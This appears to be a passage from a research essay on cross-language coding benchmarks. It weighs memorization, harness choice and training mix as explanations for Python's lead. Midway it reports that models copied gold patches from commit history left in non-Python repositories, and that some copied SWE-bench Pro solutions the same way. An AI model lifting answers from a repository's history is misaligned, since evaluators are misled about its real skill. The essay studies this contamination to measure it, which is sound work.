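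This design stops models from using remembered issues and fixes, but they can still use remembered code because the deleted functions are public. A model that has memorized a project's source should do very well. If models remembered Python projects much better than Java ones, Python should have an advantage here. Python did not come first, which is some evidence against a general Python advantage from memory. However, the 105 repositories are not specifically Django and the other SWE-bench projects, and those projects may be a special case.

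The languages also differ in how much code a model has to write. Yu and colleagues class tasks as easy, medium or hard by their size. With Claude Code as the harness, the average resolve rate falls from 55.2% on easy tasks to 7.4% on hard ones, so even a modest difference in the mix of sizes could change how the languages rank. The ranking also depends on the scoring. When partial solutions earn credit, Go comes last instead of JavaScript, while Java stays first.

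Python scores highest on the 100 observability tasks in *APEX-SWE* (2026), which involve diagnosing faults from the information a running system produces. The average score across 11 models was 27.3% in Python, 20.4% in Go, 20.0% in C++, 12.1% in TypeScript and 10.0% in Java. The paper attributes the 17-point lead over Java to how easily a model can get feedback by running the code. This explanation fits Python, an interpreted language that needs no separate build step, and doesn't involve memorization. But there are only 25 tasks each in Python and TypeScript, so the 15-point difference between them could have a standard error of as much as 11 points.

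### Fixes left in the repository

Comparisons between languages also become unfair if models can copy the gold patch from a repository's later history in only some of the languages.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software that prepared the SWE-bench Multilingual tasks deleted the later commit history from Python repositories but not from the others, so models could find the fixes in the non-Python repositories. Some task descriptions even included pull request numbers that a model could search for.

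The researchers ran eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks in the OpenClaw harness, with and without the later history. No model scored higher without it. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model ran only once in each condition, so a 2-point loss could be chance, but the consistent direction and the size of the largest losses are hard to explain by chance.

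This fault raises scores in every language except Python, so it makes Python's lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 scored 7.1 points higher on Verified than on Multilingual. If copying also added 8 points to the Multilingual score in Anthropic's runs, the lead without copying would be about 15 points. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic may well have cleaned its environments, and a different harness could lead the model to look in different places. The fault could also explain part of the narrowing of Python's lead between 2025 and 2026, since newer models may be better at finding the answers.

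Copying could also affect Anthropic's screen for memorized solutions, which can't distinguish a copied patch from a memorized one. Some of the apparent memorization of Multilingual tasks might therefore be copying.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' histories, which had already led the evaluation company Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark from its rankings.

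Even with clean repositories, a fair comparison has to hold the harness constant. Zheng and colleagues tested seven harnesses on the Multilingual tasks plus 50 from Verified. With Qwen 3.6-flash, scores ranged from 38.5% to 62.8% depending on the harness. However, a harness designed for Python can be adapted successfully to another language. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) replaced its harness's Python debugger with one for Go and tested the harness on Go issues from Pro. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it resolved 36.0% of them, compared with 32.0% and 30.0% for two other harnesses.

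### Fresh issues in several languages

Fresh issues collected the same way in several languages would allow the comparison set out at the start: the drop from old to fresh tasks in Python minus the drop in another language. Benchmarks that cover one language can't provide it on their own. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists a Java benchmark with 91 tasks from 6 repositories and a Rust benchmark with 500 tasks from 34, but neither has Python tasks to compare with. Neither does SWE-Sharp-Bench, a C# benchmark.

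SWE-bench-Live has a multilingual edition built with an automated pipeline. Its Hugging Face page lists 413 tasks. If these were split equally among five languages, each would have about 83, and the difference between two languages' scores would have a standard error of nearly 8 points. Samples of that size are large enough to detect a gap like the one in *Multi-SWE-bench*, but much too small to measure a contribution of a few points from memorization.

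*SWE-rebench V2* has far more tasks, with about 6,900 in Python and 6,600 in Go out of 32,079. With 1,500 old and 1,500 fresh tasks in each language, the difference between the Python and Go drops would have a standard error of just over 2 points. The tasks end in 2025, so the test would suit an older model whose developer has published the date its training data ended. For newer models, Dobrovolskii and colleagues can restrict their pipeline to tasks created after a chosen date.

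Even in a large sample, test quality may differ between old and fresh tasks. SWE-Bench++, another multilingual pipeline, tries to reduce faults in its tasks. According to Dobrovolskii and colleagues, it adds missing interface details to the task descriptions and drops tasks that failed attempts show to be faulty.

### Separating skill from familiarity

Translating the same problem into several languages is the simplest way to compare skill. Suppose a model has to write a function that merges overlapping time intervals, first in Python and then in Java, Go and Rust. The tests check the same inputs and outputs each time. The idea is equally difficult in every language, and there is no project layout for the model to have memorized.

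Even in such a comparison, part of the Python lead may come from recall, because the model may have seen the solution in Python and have to translate it from memory into other languages. Newly written problems avoid this. Short problems also leave out much of what makes repository work hard, such as finding the right file, building the project and interpreting its test output. A model could be equally good at short exercises in Python and Java and still struggle with Java's build tools.

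Repository tasks in rare languages give some idea of how well models' coding skill extends beyond common languages. On the repaired benchmark by Dobrovolskii and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 81.5% of 202 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 78.4%. The researchers had first removed most of the tasks that Qwen 3.8 27B solved in all three attempts, which left fewer easy tasks. Opus 5.5 passed all 12 Erlang tasks on every attempt.

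None of these 13 languages has nearly as much public code as Python, yet the best models of late 2026 did not score poorly on them. This suggests that models don't need that much code in a language to become competent in it, and that these models can apply what they have learned in common languages to uncommon ones. They may remember some of the fixes, because the tasks come from public repositories. The benchmark also has no Python tasks, so it doesn't show how large Python's remaining lead is.

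Earlier models may have had a real advantage in Python because of how developers trained them to work as agents, using tools over many steps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when the tests pass. This training requires thousands of projects that run reliably, and the early public collections were mostly in Python. *SWE-rebench V2* describes SWE-Gym as a Python training environment and SWE-smith as a collection of artificial bugs in Python repositories. The original SWE-rebench also covers only Python, while Python makes up 21.6% of the tasks in the newer set.

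A model trained on Python tasks learns the language, but it also learns to run Python's testing tools, read its error messages and recover from a failed installation. These habits count as skill, even though they come from an unbalanced training set. Commercial developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their training tasks, so outsiders usually can't tell how closely it resembles the mix in public collections.

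A training experiment could show how much of the gap comes from a lack of practice. Suppose a model resolves 60% of a set of Python tasks and 40% of a set of Go tasks, and its Go score rises to 58% after researchers train it on Go tasks from repositories that don't appear in the test. The model can't have learned the fixes for the test tasks from other projects, so most of the 18-point gain must come from skill.

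Closing the gap in this way still wouldn't prove that a lack of skill had caused all of it. If 10 of the 60 points in Python came from memory, the model's Python score without memory would be 50%. After the extra training, the model would be better at Go than at Python, but its memory of the Python tasks would nearly make up the difference. Testing it on fresh Python tasks would reveal this.

The experiment also needs a second copy of the model that receives the same amount of extra training in Python. If that copy also improves by 18 points in Go, the original model lacked general practice as an agent, and its weakness was not specific to Go.

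Familiarity could explain the gain instead if the training and test tasks share repositories. A training set drawn from thousands of public projects may well include some of those in SWE-bench Multilingual. A model trained on older issues from Caddy, the web server behind 14 of the Multilingual tasks, will learn where Caddy's files are, and its score will rise without any improvement in Go. Removing every test repository and any renamed copies from the training set would rule out most of this effect.

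*SWE-rebench V2* presents a collection of tasks built for this kind of training but does not include the experiment, because a convincing multilingual run would need much more computing infrastructure. It does check that the tasks leave models room to improve. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 25.2% of them when allowed one attempt and 32.7% when allowed three.
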